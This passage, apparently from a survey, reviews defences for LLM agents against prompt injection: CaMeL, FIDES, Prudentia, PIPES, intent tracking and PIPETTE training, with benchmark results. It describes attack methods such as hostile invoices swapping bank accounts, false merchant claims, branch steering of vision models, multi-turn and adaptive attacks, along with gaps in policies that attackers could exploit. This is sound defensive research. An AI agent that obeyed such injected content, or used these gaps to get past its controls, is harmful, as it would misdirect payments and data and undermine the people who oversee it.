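| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any untrusted data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
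| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans without seeing untrusted data, and a model without tools reads it | The values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives | The values that the program handles |
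| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request from the context once it has served its purpose | The first step, which still depends on the request |

The last pattern is for cases where the user is hostile or has pasted in hostile text. The others mainly deal with third-party data.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files, a hostile file could contain instructions to send other documents to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate isolated model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file could still be wrongly included in the email, but the attacker could also get a file included by submitting a real invoice.

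### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and coauthors introduced in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with rules about where data may go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. For the invoice agent, they would work as follows:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the invoice, calls the checking tool, pays if the answer is "genuine" and otherwise escalates.
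2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs a value from free text, such as the amount due, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns the value in a fixed format.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

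The policies are necessary because an attacker can still influence the arguments. If an invoice lists the attacker's bank account, the quarantined model will return a valid account number, and the program will pay it. A policy can require the number to come from the company's supplier register. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a separate defence, ROPE, built around this kind of rule. ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if the value comes from the user, a source with explicit authorization or an authoritative record.

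CaMeL guarantees that the planner alone determines which calls the program can make, in what order and under what conditions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control flow integrity. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes the rule for data, under which changing untrusted data can't change any value that passes a test for being trusted. But the policy must test the right values. In that paper's example, the policy for sending email checks the subject and body but accepts a recipient taken from an untrusted message, so an attacker could still change who receives the email.

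The guarantee assumes that the user's request, the planner and the tools' code are trustworthy and the tags are correct. It also requires someone to write policies for each application. *Evolution Under Fire* left CaMeL out of one comparison because CaMeL's interpreter and benchmark-specific policies didn't fit the common test setup.

CaMeL checks each call when it happens, which makes it hard to state rules about a whole run, such as "every disputed invoice must eventually reach a person". Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. They convert the program into a finite-state model and use a model checker to test such rules on every possible path. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives it as feedback and tries to repair the program. This avoids wasting time and tokens on a plan that would fail at its last step. But the finite-state model lets every loop repeat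 any number of times, so the checker may reject a safe program.

### Labels that follow the data

Writing the whole program in advance is awkward when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the planner choose one step at a time and uses labels to limit its actions.

Each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted and has a list of permitted readers. Data derived from several sources inherits their strictest restrictions, so a summary of a trusted contract and an untrusted email is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it. One policy allows consequential actions only if the decision to act and the action's arguments are trusted. Designers can relax this policy for particular arguments, such as the text of a message. Another policy allows the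 agent to send data only to people who may read it.

With labels alone, the agent could do little after reading one untrusted email, because all its later decisions would be untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted fields in variables. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or use a quarantined model to extract information from it. If the planner reads the contents directly, the planner's context becomes untrusted.

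The labels can also record how much information an answer may carry. A policy might let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document influence a payment, but not free text from the same document. A yes or no can't contain an instruction to pay another account, but it can still be false. An adversary who controls the checking tool's report can then only choose between "genuine" and "fraudulent", and the 0.28 limit applies again.

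FIDES formally guarantees only that confidential data doesn't flow directly to places it shouldn't go. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something about that data. Blocking these indirect flows too would rule out too many useful actions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injections in the data. Using GPT-4o, an unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks, and FIDES with its policies carried out none. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack:

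| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Except in travel, FIDES recovers much of the task success lost with labels alone, but it still completes only about half as many banking and Slack tasks as the unprotected agent. Some of this loss is intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or made incorrect or unnecessary tool calls. With the reasoning model o1, success on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. The tests left out the restricted answer formats.

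The count of zero successful attacks also depends on how the evaluation was done. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, but the designer of a real system has no such list of attacks and may overlook a field. They also reviewed the benchmark's counts by hand and excluded attacks that only changed the text of a message, which a company whose agent writes to customers might well count.

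### Comparing restrictions with human approval

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but considers the usual comparison with an unprotected agent unfair. In practice, many agents need a person to approve every consequential action, and benchmarks don't count those approvals against the unprotected agent. An agent with labels needs approval only for actions that its policy can't clear.

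They therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks. On AgentDojo, adding basic labels and policies cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their own agent, Prudentia, gives its planner the policies so that the planner can avoid steps that would need approval. Compared with FIDES, it cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approval.

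Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action based on it. In the paper's example, one endorsement of an email containing ten tasks replaces ten separate approvals. For the invoice agent, a person could endorse a supplier's batch file in the same way. But if the person misses a hostile line in the file, the agent can act on it without further approval. The experiments counted approvals only in successful runs without attacks and assumed that the person would always approve, so they measure how much work the design saves but not how well people spot a hostile document.

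### Steering the agent within its plan

Hostile data can still influence which branch of a fixed plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and study it in agents that operate a computer through its screen. In these agents, a planner writes all the branches in advance, and a quarantined vision model reports what is on the screen. An attacker who controls part of a web page can make the vision model report something false, so the agent follows a branch that suits the attacker.

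Policies help less here because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. The same action might close a notice or open a hostile site. Foerster and colleagues instead use redundancy, checking the screenshot against the page's underlying structure or consulting a second vision model. They also built attacks to expose the weaknesses of each check. An attacker may control both the page's appearance and its structure, in which case agreement between the two is not independent evidence that the page is safe.

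These agents also need much larger plans. Their programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the isolated agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. A fixed plan suits an invoice agent with a few well-defined tools much better than an agent that must navigate unfamiliar websites.

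### Checking each part of an output against its source

An agent whose actions are restricted can still believe false claims. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) studies attacks that contain no instructions but make claims that their source has no authority to make. In one example, a user asks for the highest-rated restaurant, and a merchant claims a higher platform rating in its own product tags. If the agent believes the claim, ordering from that merchant appears to fulfill the user's request, so a filter that reviews actions allows the order.

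PIPES checks each output before the agent reads it:

1. It divides the output into parts with a single source, such as a field in a database record or one email in an inbox.
2. It gives each part a prior, which describes what that part should contain, and a rank based on how far the system trusts its source.
3. It checks numbers and other fixed formats with ordinary code. A language model then flags any text that goes beyond its prior or contradicts a more trusted source.
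4. The system removes the flagged parts, shows them with a warning, blocks the output or asks a person.

For open-ended content such as email, the prior also depends on why the agent asked for it. If the agent opens an inbox to find a verification code from GitHub, it should expect an email from GitHub that contains a code.

Suppose a supplier writes in a note on an invoice that the checking service has already approved the invoice. PIPES should remove the note whether or not it is true, because suppliers have no authority to report the service's results. But an inflated amount in the amount field fits the prior for that field and would pass unless a more trusted record, such as the purchase order, contradicted it. PIPES also uses numbers as trusted reference data once they pass the format check, which would be a mistake for any number the supplier writes, including the bank account number.

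The experiments used an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrote its text after each failure, with up to ten attempts per case. It could see the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdicts. The tasks came from two benchmarks, VitaBench (deliveries, local services and travel) and AgentDyn (shopping, GitHub and daily life). The table averages the results over all six areas:

| Defence | Attack success, Gemma 4 31B | Task success without attack, Gemma 4 31B | Attack success, GPT-5.6 Luna |
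|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| A model reviews each action | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% |
| PromptArmor, which removes injected instructions | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% |
| DRIFT, which filters outputs and restricts actions | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% |

PIPES had the lowest attack success on both models and didn't reduce average task success on either. But it has no formal guarantee, because a language model makes the judgements. Each area had only 20 to 69 attack cases, and zero successes in 20 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. The attacker controlled only one part of one output, so the results don't cover several hostile sources that support one another.

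Without a defence, attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna had an average success rate of 6.7% on AgentDyn and 36.5% on VitaBench. The VitaBench attacks reused cases built from Gemma's runs, which may have made them less effective against Luna.

### Keeping a running estimate of intent

An attacker can also spread an attack over several messages or documents that each look harmless. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (Singh, Pahuja and colleagues, 2026) models this as a POMDP in which the hidden state is whether someone is attacking. Suppose 1% of sessions are hostile and a certain kind of odd request is five times as likely in a hostile session. A filter that scores each such request separately would put the probability of an attack at 4.8% every time, but three independent requests together raise it to 56%.

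Their defence is for agents that answer questions from retrieved documents. A separate language model inspects the user's query, the agent's chosen action, the retrieved documents, the tool outputs and the final answer. For each item, it reads the item and its earlier notes, updates the notes, and then approves, edits or refuses the item. The notes serve as a substitute for a POMDP belief, but they are text rather than a probability distribution, so nothing ensures that the model updates them according to Bayes' rule.

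The POMDP analysis shows that adding memory can't lower the value of the best possible policy, because a policy can ignore it. It also shows that extra checkpoints detect nothing new if a filter without memory classifies a hostile item the same way at each one, just as copied reports add no new evidence. Neither result gives an upper bound on how often an attack succeeds.

The tests used 43,774 attacks on an agent running GPT-4o:

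| Type of attack | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in retrieved documents | 76.5% | 15.7% |
| Hostile text in images, read by a text scanner | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Hostile images read directly | 10.1% | 5.5% |
| Hostile requests from the user | 59.0% | 4.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks on the agent's reasoning | 48.5% | 8.9% |
| Attacks that switch the agent's choice of tool | 82.1% | 63.5% |

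The defence barely helped against attacks on tool choice because the hostile requests looked much like legitimate ones. Remembering more history doesn't help if nothing in it distinguishes an attack from normal use. Singh and colleagues recommend fixed rules for this case, such as lists of permitted tools and checks on the arguments passed to them. An invoice agent would have the same difficulty with a well-made fraudulent invoice from a new supplier.

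In a separate test on hostile documents, attacks succeeded 56.7% of the time against the defence without memory and 30.3% of the time with it. The 30.3% is nearly twice the 15.7% in the main results for the same type of attack, so the test is better evidence that memory helps than of how much it helps.

Answers to ordinary questions remained about as relevant as before, but the average response time rose from 2.6 to 8.6 seconds. The attacks were all chosen in advance, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might optimize text against the defence. The inspecting model also has to read hostile text.

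### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

A designer who controls the model can also use adversarial training, in which the agent learns to complete the user's task despite injections that another model generates. The agent can't refuse to use data that contains an injection, because that data usually also contains information it needs. If training only scores whole runs as successes or failures, the agent may learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious.

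*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) found that training against a more successful attacker doesn't necessarily make an agent more resistant to new attacks. During training against the small model Qwen3-4B, one attack generator succeeded 68.75% of the time and another 33.39%. The most effective of three new attacks then succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained with the stronger generator, compared with 27.5% against the agent trained with the weaker one. One reason the paper gives is that a generator keeps rewording a trick once it works, and training on thousands of variations may teach the agent to resist only that trick.

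PIPETTE rewards the generator for attacks that combinations of earlier strategies can't explain. It also gives the agent feedback on individual words or word fragments, so training can discourage the parts of a response that follow the injection while keeping the parts that serve the user. Across three models on AgentDojo, attackers who revised their text over repeated attempts succeeded 0% to 10% of the time. Without attacks, the models' task success stayed close to its level before this training. These are good results for a defence that adds no restrictions, but training can't guarantee that the agent will resist a strategy the generator never found.

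### Attackers who keep trying

Much of this evidence depends on how hard the attacker tried. He et al. distinguish static attacks, which use text written in advance, from iterative attacks, which query the agent repeatedly and revise the text after each failure. If a defence stops 90% of attempts and attempts succeed independently, an attacker with ten tries gets through at least once about 65% of the time. To reduce that to 2.3%, the defence must stop about 99.8% of attempts. Real attackers may do better because they learn from each failure.

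If fixed attacks rarely succeed, that is therefore only weak evidence that a filter or a trained model works. Kolluri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and coauthors, who found that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against prompt injection. The ten attempts in the PIPES tests are also few by current standards, since He and colleagues describe searches that use hundreds of queries per task, and the 2.3% could rise with more attempts. For an invoice agent, limiting how often a supplier can resubmit a rejected invoice would reduce the number of attempts.

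Rewording an invoice doesn't change its label, so this kind of search is much less useful against CaMeL or FIDES. An attacker would instead look for a field with the wrong label, a policy that leaves an important argument unchecked, or a branch that would help the attacker if the agent took it. A designer can test for these weaknesses by assuming that the attacker controls every untrusted value and trying the most harmful values that the policies allow. If the only untrusted value that affects a payment is a yes-or-no answer, the designer has two cases to check for each invoice.
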